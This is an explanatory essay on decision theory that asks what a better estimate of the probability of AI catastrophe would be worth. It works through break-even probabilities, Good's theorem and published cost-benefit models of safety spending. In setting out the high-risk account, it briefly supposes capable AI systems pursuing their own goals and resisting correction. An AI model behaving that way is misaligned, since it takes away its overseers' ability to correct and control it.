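# The value of better estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe

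## What does it mean to put a value on a better probability estimate?

An AI catastrophe is a disaster affecting whole societies, caused either by AI systems that escape their makers' control or by people who use AI to do harm. The worst kind is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Governments and AI companies could adopt policies that might make a catastrophe less likely, from safety tests before release to a halt on training larger models. All of these policies would cost money or delay benefits. Whether a policy is worthwhile depends on how likely a catastrophe is without it, and informed people's estimates of that probability differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

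People can try to improve their estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe by debating it, doing forecasting research, running experiments on AI models, or making decisions in stages and learning from what happens in between. These efforts take time and money, so it makes sense to ask what a better estimate would be worth. In decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, the standard measure is the value of information, which is how much the expected outcome of a decision improves if the decision-maker learns something before deciding. This value depends on the decision as well as on the fact learned, so answering a question that experts have debated for years can have a value of zero if every answer would lead to the same choice.

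### The baseline probability

The baseline probability is the chance of an AI catastrophe if nobody adopts the policy under discussion. It matters so much because it multiplies through the whole estimate of what the policy achieves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the standard identity from risk analysis. Write $A$ for the catastrophe and $L$ for a loss that is zero unless $A$ happens. Then

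$$\mathbb{E}[L] = P(A) \times \mathbb{E}[L \mid A],$$

or in words, the expected loss is the probability of the catastrophe times the average loss if it comes. Suppose a policy removes a fraction $r$ of the probability and leaves the size of the loss alone. Its expected benefit is then $r \times P(A) \times \mathbb{E}[L \mid A]$. Someone whose baseline probability is 200 times a colleague's will, if they agree on everything else, compute a benefit 200 times as large.

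People dispute the size of the loss too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that the identity contains no agreed value for humanity's future, so anyone estimating the loss has to choose which consequences to count. Some choices produce very large estimates. In one scenario of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to eliminate an extinction risk that looks almost negligible.

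An invented example makes the arithmetic concrete. All its numbers are illustrative. Let a catastrophe cost 20 years of world output, which is 2,000 per cent of one year's output. Let a policy remove a tenth of the risk, so that a baseline probability of 20% would fall to 18%. If $p$ is the baseline probability, the policy's benefit in per cent of one year's world output is

$$b(p) = 0.1 \times 2000 \times p = 200p.$$

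The policy costs $C = 15$ in the same units, or nearly eight weeks of world output. It pays for itself if $200p$ is greater than 15, that is, if $p$ is above 7.5%. This is the policy's break-even probability, the baseline probability at which its expected benefit equals its cost.

Now suppose the decision-maker thinks two accounts of the risk are equally likely. The policy costs 15 on either account. On the low-risk account, $p$ is 0.1% and the policy's benefit is 0.2. On the high-risk account, $p$ is 20% and the benefit is 40. (These probabilities are close to the estimates of two groups of forecasters who debated the question with each other.) If she knew which account was right, she would adopt the policy only if it was the high-risk one.

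### Being unsure of a probability

People can be uncertain about a probability even though a probability already expresses uncertainty. Heckerman and Jimison (2013), in *A Perspective on Confidence and Its Use in Focusing Attention*, explain that people feel unable to name a probability when the event depends on other events whose outcomes they do not know. In their example, a football fan hesitates over his team's chance of winning because he does not know whether the league will suspend the star player, whether the field will be dry, or whether the players will get a promised bonus. He can give the chance of a win under each combination of these conditions, and his figures range from 0.4 to 0.7. Weighting each figure by the probability of its combination gives an overall chance of 0.53.

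The two accounts of AI risk play the same role as the suspension and the state of the field. In one account, for example, engineers catch and correct the faults of AI systems much as they have with other technologies, while in the other, capable systems come to pursue their own goals and resist correction. Each account implies its own level of risk, so being unsure about the baseline probability means being unsure which account is right.

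Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, uses the example of nuclear power plants to examine how someone should decide when unsure of a probability. He imagines a "definitive" number, which the person would adopt as the probability if she knew it, and treats her doubt as doubt about that number. To be consistent, anyone who must decide without further information has to use the mean of the possible definitive numbers rather than the median, which some had suggested.

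Given equal confidence in the two accounts, the right probability to act on in the example is the mean, 10.05%, even though neither account implies it and nobody in either camp would defend it. Someone who instead averaged 0.1% and 20% on a logarithmic scale would get about 1.4%, put the benefit at 2.8 and mistakenly turn the policy down. That average is too low because an even chance that the 20% account is right adds 10 percentage points to the overall probability, however low the other estimate is.

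So the spread around the mean doesn't affect a choice that has to be made today. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* concludes that when a final decision must rest on the information available now, there is no value in quantifying and displaying uncertainty about probabilities, though official guidance urges risk analysts to do so. A legislature voting on the policy this afternoon needs only the mean, 10.05%. The spread matters if the legislature might learn which account is right before it votes.

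### What the right answer would be worth

The expected value of perfect information is the value of learning the true answer before deciding. When the answer in question is the true baseline probability, the formula is

$$\text{EVPI} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; b(p) - C)\big] - \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[b(p)] - C\big).$$

The zeros represent not adopting the policy. Both terms of the formula involve averaging over the accounts and choosing the better option, but in opposite orders. In the first term, the decision-maker learns which account is right before she chooses, so the formula averages the results of choices made with that knowledge. In the second term, she averages over the accounts and then chooses once.

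Raiffa and Schlaifer developed this kind of calculation for business problems in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard wrote about the value of information in a 1966 paper. Health economists now use the calculation to ask whether further research on a treatment is worth paying for. For example, *Value of information analysis in telehealth for chronic heart failure management* analyses the choice between keeping usual care for heart patients and adopting one of two alternatives. It also subtracts the pay-off with current information from the pay-off with perfect information.

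Acting on the average, the decision-maker expects a benefit of $200 \times 0.1005 = 20.1$ from the costly policy. She pays 15 and comes out 5.1 ahead, so she adopts it. With perfect information, she adopts it only if the high-risk account is right, which happens half the time and yields $40 - 15 = 25$. Otherwise she keeps her money. Her expected gain is therefore 12.5, and the information is worth $12.5 - 5.1 = 7.4$. This matches the expected loss that the information prevents. Without it, she pays 15 for a benefit of 0.2 half the time, which wastes 14.8, and half of 14.8 is 7.4.

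No research into which account is right could be worth more than 7.4 per cent of a year's world output to someone who faces this choice with these beliefs.

The figure of 7.4 is a ceiling on the value of only one kind of research. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* distinguishes the value of learning everything from the value of "partial" perfect information, which is the most that research on a single input could be worth. The 7.4 is a partial value in this sense, because a decision-maker who learns that the high-risk account is right still knows only that the chance of catastrophe is one in five, not whether catastrophe will happen.

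An oracle that could also reveal whether the catastrophe will happen if nobody adopts the policy would be worth more. Suppose the policy averts one in ten of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. There is a 10.05% chance that the oracle predicts the catastrophe, in which case she adopts the policy and gains $200 - 15 = 185$. Otherwise she doesn't adopt it. Her expected gain is 18.6, which makes the oracle worth about 13.5, nearly twice the value of knowing the right account. Howard's general rule is that knowing whether the event will occur is worth at least as much as knowing its definitive probability.

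Research does not supply oracles of this kind, because a study can at best show how the world works, which may still leave the outcome open. Howard's case involved a group of nuclear plants, where one plant's failure can significantly raise the probability we should assign to another's. Researchers on AI lack this source of evidence, because nobody will observe a first existential catastrophe and then revise the estimate for the next.

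### Changing a belief and changing a decision

Real evidence is sometimes wrong. The expected value of imperfect information is the value of such evidence, and it is calculated as above, except that the decision-maker ends up with a revised estimate instead of the truth.

A study might point to the right account 80% of the time, whichever account that is. Since she began by finding the two equally likely, a high-risk result leaves her 80% sure of the high-risk account. Her baseline probability rises to $0.8 \times 20\% + 0.2 \times 0.1\% = 16.0\%$, and the policy has a net benefit of 17.0. A low-risk result lowers her estimate to 4.1%, which is below the break-even probability. The policy would then have a net loss of 6.8, so she drops it. Each result comes up half the time, so her expected net benefit with the study is half of 17.0, or 8.5. Without the study it is 5.1, so the study is worth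 $8.5 - 5.1 = 3.4$.

If the study is right only 55% of the time, a high-risk result raises her estimate to 11.0% and a low-risk result lowers it to 9.1%. Both are above the 7.5% threshold, so she adopts the policy whatever the study finds. The study is therefore worth nothing to her, even though either result would change her view of the risk.

| How often the study is right | Estimate after a low-risk result | Estimate after a high-risk result | Policy's net benefit after a low-risk result | Policy's net benefit after a high-risk result | Worth of the study |
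|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 9.1% | 11.0% | 3.1 | 7.1 | 0 |
| 80% | 4.1% | 16.0% | −6.8 | 17.0 | 3.4 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 20% | −14.8 | 25 | 7.4 |

With these numbers, a study has value only if it is right more than about 63% of the time. Above that, its value rises linearly with its accuracy, up to 7.4.

De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove the general version. They define a "confidence set" of all the beliefs at which the acts that look best now would still be best. Information has a positive value if and only if there is some chance that it will move the decision-maker's belief out of this set. For the costly policy, the set runs from 7.5% upwards. A study's value in the example is 200 times the average distance by which its results push the estimate below 7.5%. A result that moved the estimate from 10% to 20% would be alarming,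 but it would add nothing to this average, because the policy was already going ahead.

The football fan is in the same position. If he is offered an even bet of 5,000 dollars on his team and has a 0.53 chance of winning, he expects to gain 300 dollars. If he can put off the bet until just before the game, he will know which of the eight combinations of conditions holds. He would still have reason to bet under seven of them, but the eighth, which has a probability of about 0.14, brings his chance of winning below one half. Declining the bet in that case saves him an expected 1,000 dollars, so Heckerman and Jimison value the delay at 0.14 times 1,000 dollars, or 140 dollars.

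The 55% study has zero value only because the choice is all or nothing. De Lara and Gossner consider someone who is deciding whether to insure a possession, and for how much, when she learns that her risk is slightly higher or lower than she thought. If she is clearly below the point at which insurance becomes worth buying, the news has no value. If she is exactly at that point, its value is proportional to the size of the revision. If she already has insurance and can adjust the amount of cover, its value is proportional to the square of the revision, which is positive but very small for small revisions. Many AI policies can also be adjusted by degree; a government can require more or less testing, for example. For such policies, a modest change in the estimate has some value, but much less than people's interest in the estimate might suggest.

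### Good's theorem

The 55% study was useless to the decision-maker, but it did her no harm. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of a person who maximises expected utility. Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should use more evidence when the probability based on less evidence is just as correct, relative to that evidence. Ramsey had already written a version of the proof in a manuscript note from the 1920s, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990). Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage proved a form of the theorem in 1954.

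The proof is short. For each act $j$ and each possible result $k$ of a study, let $f(j,k)$ be the expected utility of the act given that result, multiplied by the probability of the result. Then

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k).$$

The person picks the best act for each result on the left side, and a single act for all results on the right. The left side cannot be smaller, because someone who has seen the result can still choose the act she would have chosen without it. In the 80% study, adopting the policy contributes 8.5 if the result is high-risk and −3.4 if it is low-risk. A person who must make the same choice in both cases does best by adopting, and gets 5.1. A person who can wait for the result adopts only if it is high-risk, and gets 8.5. The two sides are equal when one act is best for every possible result, as in the 55% study.

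Evidence about AI rarely makes anything certain, and much of it consists of argument. The theorem still holds in both cases. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends it to evidence that only shifts probabilities. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, drops almost every assumption about what causes the change of mind, so the theorem can apply even when the change comes from thinking alone. The person must still regard the coming change as learning, which implies that her present estimate equals the average of the estimates she might hold afterwards. Someone who is sure that a debate will leave her more worried, whatever anyone says in it, does not meet this condition. Either she should already be more worried or she does not trust the debate to inform her.

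Most information is not free, so it is worth getting only if its value exceeds its cost. We can compare the two without knowing what an inquiry will find, as long as we have a rough idea of how far it might move the estimate. In Heckerman and Jimison's example, the football fan has one hour before the offer of the bet lapses. He guesses that after an hour's analysis his estimate is as likely as not to end up between 0.5 and 0.6, and he values the hour at 50 dollars. From this they calculate that the analysis is worth about 150 dollars, so he should do it.

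Some of the theorem's other conditions are harder to meet. The inquiry must not alter the thing under study. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. A laboratory that built a dangerous model to find out whether such models are dangerous would run a similar risk. The person must also expect to interpret the result correctly and then choose the best act based on it. A government that expected to misread or ignore its own studies would not have the theorem's guarantee.

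Other people's reactions are a further difficulty. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee does not hold in strategic settings, where one party's actions change the probabilities of different states of the world, and that extra information can then lower expected utility. AI policy is partly a contest between companies and states that watch one another. If a study reassures one government and a rival responds by speeding up its own programme, the risk is no longer the one the researchers measured, and the first government may be worse off than if nobody had done the study.

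## Which decisions would a better estimate change?

Knowing the baseline probability was valuable for the costly policy because its break-even point, 7.5%, lies well between the two accounts' estimates. Suppose a cheap policy also removes a tenth of the risk but costs only 1% of a year's world output. It breaks even at a baseline probability of 0.5%. Its benefit is still 0.2% of a year's output on the low-risk account and 40% on the high-risk one, so an analyst who tried to value it would have to report a 200-fold range.

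Resolving that range is worth little to the decision-maker. Acting on the average, she expects a benefit of 20.1 from a policy that costs 1, for a net gain of 19.1. If she learned that the low-risk account was right, she would drop the policy and save 0.8. She has an even chance of learning this, so perfect information adds only 0.4 to her expected gain. Someone who would adopt a policy anyway can gain from learning $p$ only by deciding not to adopt it, which can never save more than the policy costs.

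The worth of knowing $p$ rises with the cost of the policy and then falls again:

| Cost | Break-even probability | Net benefit, low-risk account | Net benefit, high-risk account | Choice without information | Worth of knowing $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05% | 0.1 | 39.9 | adopt | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5% | −0.8 | 39 | adopt | 0.4 |
| 15 | 7.5% | −14.8 | 25 | adopt | 7.4 |
| 20.1 | 10.05% | −19.9 | 19.9 | either | 9.95 |
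| 30 | 15% | −29.8 | 10 | reject | 5 |
| 45 | 22.5% | −44.8 | −5 | reject | 0 |

The peak comes where the break-even probability equals her present estimate, because there she has no idea which way to decide.

Certainty would be worth 0.4% of world output, or more than $400 billion, which is far more than any study would cost. But a study can be wrong. Being right 63% of the time was enough for the costly policy, while for the cheap one a study would have to be right about 98% of the time before a low-risk result could bring her estimate below 0.5%. It is hard to imagine research on AI risk being that accurate, so for cheap policies the practical value of studying $p$ is close to zero.

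### Counting future generations

In the example, the loss from a catastrophe was 20 years of world output. Counting the people who would otherwise have lived in later centuries might make the loss a thousand times larger. The costly policy's benefit would then be 200 on the low-risk account and 40,000 on the high-risk one. Both far exceed its cost of 15, so information about $p$ has no value for that choice.

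A much smaller multiple would be enough. The policy passes on both accounts if the loss exceeds 1,500 years of world output, 75 times the original figure, and fails on both if the loss is below seven and a half years of output. So two people with the same beliefs about $p$ can disagree about whether to study it if only one of them counts future generations.

Longtermists, who give great weight to how humanity's distant future goes, often argue that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley object that this argument "overshoots", because it would have governments impose extreme burdens on living people for minuscule reductions in risk. For example, governments might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or build underground colonies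 whose residents never leave. Shulman and Thornley see this as a political problem, since voters would not put up with such policies for long.

Even with enormous stakes, $p$ matters again if the decision-maker has a fixed budget. Suppose she has 15 to spend and must put all of it into either the AI policy or a policy that removes a tenth of the risk from engineered pandemics. Let the pandemic risk be 3%, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for the next century, and the two catastrophes be equally bad. With the loss a thousand times larger, the pandemic policy has a benefit of 6,000 and the AI policy an average benefit of 20,100, so she chooses the AI policy. But if the low-risk account is right, the AI policy's benefit is only 200, which is 5,800 less than she would have gained from the pandemic policy. Perfect information would prevent that loss half the time, so it is worth 2,900. Whatever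 the size of the catastrophic loss, the AI policy is the better choice whenever $p$ is above 3%.

The same thing happens if the policy itself could cause a catastrophe. Suppose the AI policy adds half a percentage point to the chance of some other disaster of the same size, perhaps because it concentrates power in a few hands. Even if we ignore its monetary cost, the policy reduces total risk only if a tenth of $p$ exceeds half a point, so $p$ must be above 5%. This threshold is the same however many future people she counts. With the larger loss, adopting the policy does 9,800 of harm if the low-risk account is right, so information about $p$ is worth 4,900.

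Some measures meant to prevent a catastrophe could themselves cost lives. Thorstad (2023) notes in *High risk, low reward* that some of the people most worried about extinction oppose research on asteroid deflection, because the technology is more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it. Delaying AI could also cost lives if AI would have led to better medicine. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) recalls his earlier finding that fairly large one-time risks of extinction can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. A decision-maker therefore cannot assume that delay is the safe option at every value of $p$.

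### If the risk never goes away

In the example, a higher $p$ always makes the policy more valuable, because the loss from a catastrophe stays the same. Thorstad argues that this can fail when danger persists. In the simplest model in *High risk, low reward*, which comes from Ord, every century has the same value $v$ and the same risk $r$ of extinction, and nothing has value after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

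$$v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

The future is worth four centuries like ours if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

Suppose a policy removes a fraction $f$ of this century's risk and doesn't change the risk in later centuries. It raises the chance of surviving this century by $fr$. Survival is worth $v/r$, counting this century and everything after it, so the policy is worth $fr \times v/r = fv$, which doesn't depend on $r$. Halving a 20% risk is worth the same as halving a 2% risk, because the people it saves face the same danger again in the next century. A policy that removes a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when risk is higher. If later centuries are more valuable than ours, a proportional cut is also worth less when risk is higher. For example, if value grows as the square of time, a 10% cut is worth 49,950 centuries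 like ours when $r$ is 0.2%, but only 4.5 when $r$ is 20%.

The result depends on the danger lasting. Thorstad also considers a "time of perils", in which risk is high, at $r$ per century, for $N$ centuries and then falls permanently. If risk is 20% per century during the perils and 0.1% afterwards, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 16 centuries if the perils last two centuries, and about 0.4 centuries if they last twenty. The main part of the value is proportional to $r(1-r)^{N-1}$, which is greatest when $r$ equals $1/N$. If the perils last five centuries, the value of the cut therefore rises with the risk up to 20% and falls beyond that.

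Thorstad doubts that risk will fall as far as this argument needs, but he leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI would itself end the dangerous period. This is a large omission for AI policy, because many people who fear AI see its arrival as a single transition that humanity either survives or doesn't. Jones also models it as a one-time risk. On that view, the fixed loss in the running example is a reasonable simplification. Thorstad's model fits better for someone who expects each generation of technology to be as dangerous as the last, and in that model learning that $p$ is high may be a reason to spend less.

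A critic can accept the model and still reject Thorstad's conclusion. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, points out that even a constant annual risk might be well below the 0.1% that the economist Nicholas Stern assumed. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. If both are equally credible, the right discount rate for the future is much closer to Ng's. We can see why by treating the two accounts of AI risk as if they described a lasting risk per century. The future would then be worth 4 centuries on one account and 999 on the other, or about 500 on average, but putting the mean risk of 10.05% into the formula gives only 9. Acting on the mean probability works for a single event, but when the risk recurs we have to average the values of the future instead.

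In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán extends the model to yearly risks, several dangerous periods and policies whose effects last for different lengths of time. In one case, extinction risk is about 0.22% a year for a century, which adds up to 20%, and 0.01% a year afterwards. Halving the risk for the first five years is worth about 28.6 years of a world like ours. He then values a much smaller cut, one ten-thousandth of the risk for five years, in twenty scenarios, and the results span about eight orders of magnitude.

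Most of that spread comes from assumptions about how valuable later years will be. If every year has the same value, replacing constant risk with a time of perils makes the cut about 18 times more valuable. Under a time of perils, the cut is about six million times more valuable if value grows with the cube of time than if it stays constant. No study of AI systems could settle how value will grow over many thousands of years, so anyone who counts the far future will remain very unsure of the stakes even if she learns $p$ exactly.

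### Learning what the policy does

The decision-maker could also study the policy instead of the risk. The example so far assumes that the policy removes exactly a tenth of the risk. Suppose instead that she thinks it equally likely to remove nothing or a fifth. The average is still a tenth, so she still expects a benefit of 20.1 and a net gain of 5.1. If she learned that the policy removes a fifth, she would adopt it for a benefit of 40.2 and a net gain of 25.2. If she learned that it removes nothing, she would not spend the 15, and her net gain would be zero. Her expected gain from deciding after she learns which is true is therefore 12.6. This is 7.5 more than she expects without the knowledge, so learning the policy's effect is worth slightly more than learning $p$, which is worth 7.4.

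Learning both is worth 11.15, less than the sum of their separate values, because the policy's effect stops mattering once she learns that the risk is low. But studying the effect is more valuable than studying $p$ when the stakes are large. If the loss were a thousand times greater, no finding about $p$ would change her mind about the costly policy. She would still have an even chance of finding that the policy does nothing, which would save her 15, so information about the effect would still be worth 7.5.

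Evidence about whether a safety measure does what it is meant to do may be easier to get than a better estimate of the probability of catastrophe. People can check whether a reporting rule makes companies disclose faults, or whether a training method reduces deception in current models. These checks don't show how much a measure reduces the risk of catastrophe, but they can identify measures that fail at their intended tasks.

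### Jones's model of spending on safety

Jones looks at how much to spend rather than whether to adopt a single policy. His starting point is Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in reduced activity when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. In his model, people consume part of their income and spend the rest on safety for a period of, say, ten years. At the end of the period there is a one-time risk of extinction,

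$$\delta(x) = (1-\phi)\,\delta_0 + \phi\,\delta_0\, e^{-\alpha N x},$$

where $x$ is spending per person and $N$ the population. The baseline risk is $\delta_0$. Spending can remove at most a fraction $\phi$ of it, and $\alpha$ governs how quickly it does so.

In his central case, Jones sets the baseline risk at 1% and assumes that spending could remove half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of this removable part. Following government practice, he values an American life at 10 million dollars, or about 180 years of average consumption. Discounting and the ten years that pass before the risk strikes reduce this to about 120 years. He gives no weight to future generations. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade.

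He then runs 10 million simulations to reflect uncertainty about these inputs. The baseline risk varies evenly between 0% and 2%, the removable fraction between none and all, the value of a life between 5 and 15 million dollars, and the wait between 5 and 20 years. He also varies how effective the spending is. The best choice is to spend at least 1% of GDP a year in 65% of the runs, and to spend nothing in 33%. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP across the runs. If the baseline risk can be as high as 10%, spending 1% or more is best in nearly 87% of them.

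The model's break-even point is the baseline risk at which the first dollar of spending just pays for itself. It is about 0.24% in the central case, based on Jones's condition for spending nothing. Justified spending rises steeply above that point, reaching 1% of GDP a year at a risk of 0.26%.

These spending levels look too high given Jones's own inputs. In the central case, half of a 1% risk can be removed, and spending a full year's GDP removes half of that, or a quarter of a percentage point. At 10 million dollars a life, that reduction is worth 25,000 dollars per person, but a year's GDP is about 85,000 dollars per person. The first dollars spent return more than the average dollar, but still less than they cost. The mismatch seems to arise because Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending as a share of ten years' income. Putting both in the same units raises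 the break-even risk tenfold, to about 2.4%, and lowers every positive spending figure in the simulations. Jones repeats the 1% of GDP conclusion in the abstract of the published chapter, but it needs this correction before anyone relies on it.

The correction matters because 0.24% is near the bottom of the disputed range, while 2.4% is well inside it. In both versions of the formula, the best amount of spending depends heavily on $p$. With a baseline risk of 0.1%, the best amount is zero. With 20%, which is well beyond anything Jones simulated, it is about 46% of GDP a year as printed and 23% as corrected. A government choosing how much to spend would therefore have good reason to pay for a better estimate, even if it was already sure it should spend something. The effectiveness of spending can matter just as much. Even in the printed version, if spending is five times less effective than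 in the central case, the best amount is zero.

### The case from present people's interests

Shulman and Thornley also leave future generations out, but they ask whether a set of measures is worth its cost. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord's estimates for the next century are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together, these give a risk of about 17% for the century, or 1.85% for a decade. That puts an American's chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

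They propose a programme against all three dangers, including better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens and research on AI safety. They estimate that it would cost less than 400 billion dollars over the decade and argue that it would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so that cut would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At 7 million dollars each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth 1.27 trillion dollars. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to 646 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

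The programme therefore breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. The baseline risk at which this happens depends on what share of the risk the programme removes. A cut of 0.1 points from 1.85% removes about 5% of the risk. If the programme removes that share whatever the baseline, it pays for itself when the combined risk for the decade is above about 1.15%. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is the better estimate, which lowers the threshold to about 0.23%. They base the 0.1-point figure on a judgement, not a measurement, that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand worlds like ours, so the case for the programme depends on that judgement as much as on the baseline.

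The threshold also depends on who pays. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans is only $646 billion, so the measure is too expensive for the United States alone, but it would be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

Sceptical estimates can also justify spending. A blog post, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, applies the method to a 2022 forecasting tournament. The superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 0.73%, where a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Removing one hundredth of that risk would be worth up to 8.4 billion dollars to the United States, though the post is informal and its author had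 not checked the workings. Domain experts in the tournament gave 5%, which in proportion makes the same cut worth about 58 billion. Both estimates would justify spending 5 billion dollars to remove a hundredth of the risk, but only the experts' estimate would justify spending 30 billion.

### Where actual measures fall

Shulman and Thornley's valuation can also be used to compare AI measures. If a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 646 billion dollars to the United States, eliminating a certain catastrophe would be worth 646 trillion. A measure that costs $C$ and removes a fraction $r$ of the risk then breaks even at

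$$p^* = \frac{C}{r \times 646 \text{ trillion dollars}}.$$

Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety research and governance. The other costs in the table, and all the fractions of risk removed, are illustrative assumptions. Licensing is assumed to cost 0.1% of US GDP a year, and a long pause 5%.

| Measure | Cost over a decade | Share of AI risk removed | Break-even probability for the decade |
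|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | $1 billion | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Safety research | $10 billion | 2% | 0.08% |
| Licensing of large models | $280 billion | 5% | 0.9% |
| Long pause | $14 trillion | 50% | 4.3% |

In the running example, reporting duties and safety research are worthwhile on both accounts, so deciding on them doesn't require resolving the dispute about $p$. Licensing and a long pause are worthwhile only on the high-risk account. Mistakes about these two measures would also cause the largest losses, so most of the value of a better estimate comes from improving decisions about them.

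The thresholds are for a single decade, but people often state their estimates for the whole period to 2100. A 20% risk spread evenly over that period is only about 3% per decade, which is too low to justify the pause even on the high-risk account. A 0.1% risk becomes about 0.013% per decade, which is too low to justify even reporting duties on the low-risk account. A mistake about the pause could waste trillions of dollars, compared with a billion at most for reporting duties. Someone considering a pause therefore needs to know when the danger is likely to come as well as how large it is.

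Some forecasters think the disagreement makes no practical difference. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the 2023 debate between sceptical and concerned forecasters whose estimates the running example roughly follows. One sceptic argued that governments should respond the same way to a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies, since both are "too damn high". Another said "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

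This is right for cheap measures. At 1%, reporting duties, safety research and even licensing are all worth their cost on the figures above, and a higher estimate would only strengthen the case for them. But the pause is worth its cost at 25% and not at 1%. Shulman and Thornley's valuation assumes a catastrophe that kills about 56% of humanity, which is close enough to the sceptic's 60% to use in his comparison. Halving a 1% risk would be worth about 3 trillion dollars to the United States, and halving a 25% risk about 81 trillion. The pause would cost 14 trillion, so a government that imposed it at 1% would lose about 11 trillion dollars in expectation, while one that refused it at 25% would give up an expected net gain of about 67 trillion.

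## What have researchers and funders judged such information to be worth?

The figure of 7.4 for the costly policy comes from an invented example, so it shows only how the calculation works. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, made a similar calculation with inputs mostly from published estimates. He asked how much a funder should be willing to pay for perfect information about global catastrophic risks, meaning events that could significantly harm or even destroy civilisation. He lists AI as one of these risks, but his worked example covers asteroids, comets and nuclear war.

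### Asteroids, comets and nuclear war

Barrett gave each danger a range of possible annual probabilities. The last column shows the average that each range implies.

| Danger | Assumed annual probability of a global catastrophe | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Visible asteroids and comets | 1 in 2 million, times a factor between 0.5 and 2 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Dark comets | between 0 and 4 in 300,000, times a similar factor | 1 in 130,000 |
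| Nuclear war | between 0 and 1 in 1,000, most likely 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,700 |

Astronomers have already found about 85% of the visible objects wider than a kilometre, and none of those has a significant chance of hitting the Earth within a century, so the first row covers only the visible objects not yet found. Dark comets reflect so little light that current systems may not detect them until they are already heading towards the Earth.

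The funder can choose between two measures. The first is a programme to track and redirect asteroids, which costs $250 million a year for 30 years, or $7.5 billion in total. It removes between 10% and 90% of the risk from visible objects, with every value in that range equally likely, and none of the risk from the other two dangers. The second is a year's supply of food for 7 billion people, which costs 70 cents per person per day, or about $1,800 billion in total. It removes between 10% and 90% of the risk from all three dangers, because survivors could live on the stores while harvests failed.

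Barrett then ran 10,000 simulations, each with its own draw from these ranges, and compared how much risk each measure removed per dollar.

| | Nuclear war included | Nuclear war left out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed per dollar by redirection | $4 \times 10^{-17}$ | $4 \times 10^{-17}$ |
| Risk removed per dollar by the stockpile | $1 \times 10^{-16}$ | $2 \times 10^{-18}$ |
| Runs in which the stockpile is the better buy | 80% | 0.1% |
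| Worth of perfect information | $2 billion | $400 million |

He used cost-effectiveness because a comparison in money would need a price for a global catastrophe. Published prices run from $10 billion to infinity, and he doubts that the usual value of a statistical life makes sense at this scale. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, explain that a catastrophe's severity multiplies the cost-effectiveness of every measure equally, so it cancels out when measures are compared. They warn that this treats all global catastrophes as equally severe, and that the cancellation is disputable if the severity is infinite.

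### Where the $400 million comes from

Without nuclear war, redirection is better value in 99.9% of the runs. Information that almost never changes the choice should be worth very little, yet Barrett's estimate of its value is more than 5% of the cost of the redirection programme.

His appendix derives the formula. A funder, he assumes, should keep paying for research until the best measure after the research, with the cost of the research added to its price, is only as cost-effective as the best measure before. Let $c_b$ be the cost of the measure that looks best before the research and $\Delta_b$ the risk it removes, and let $c_a$ and $\Delta_a$ be the same quantities for the measure that looks best afterwards. The most that the funder should pay, $w$, then satisfies

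$$\frac{\Delta_b}{c_b} = \frac{\Delta_a}{c_a + w}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = c_b\,\frac{\Delta_a}{\Delta_b} - c_a.$$

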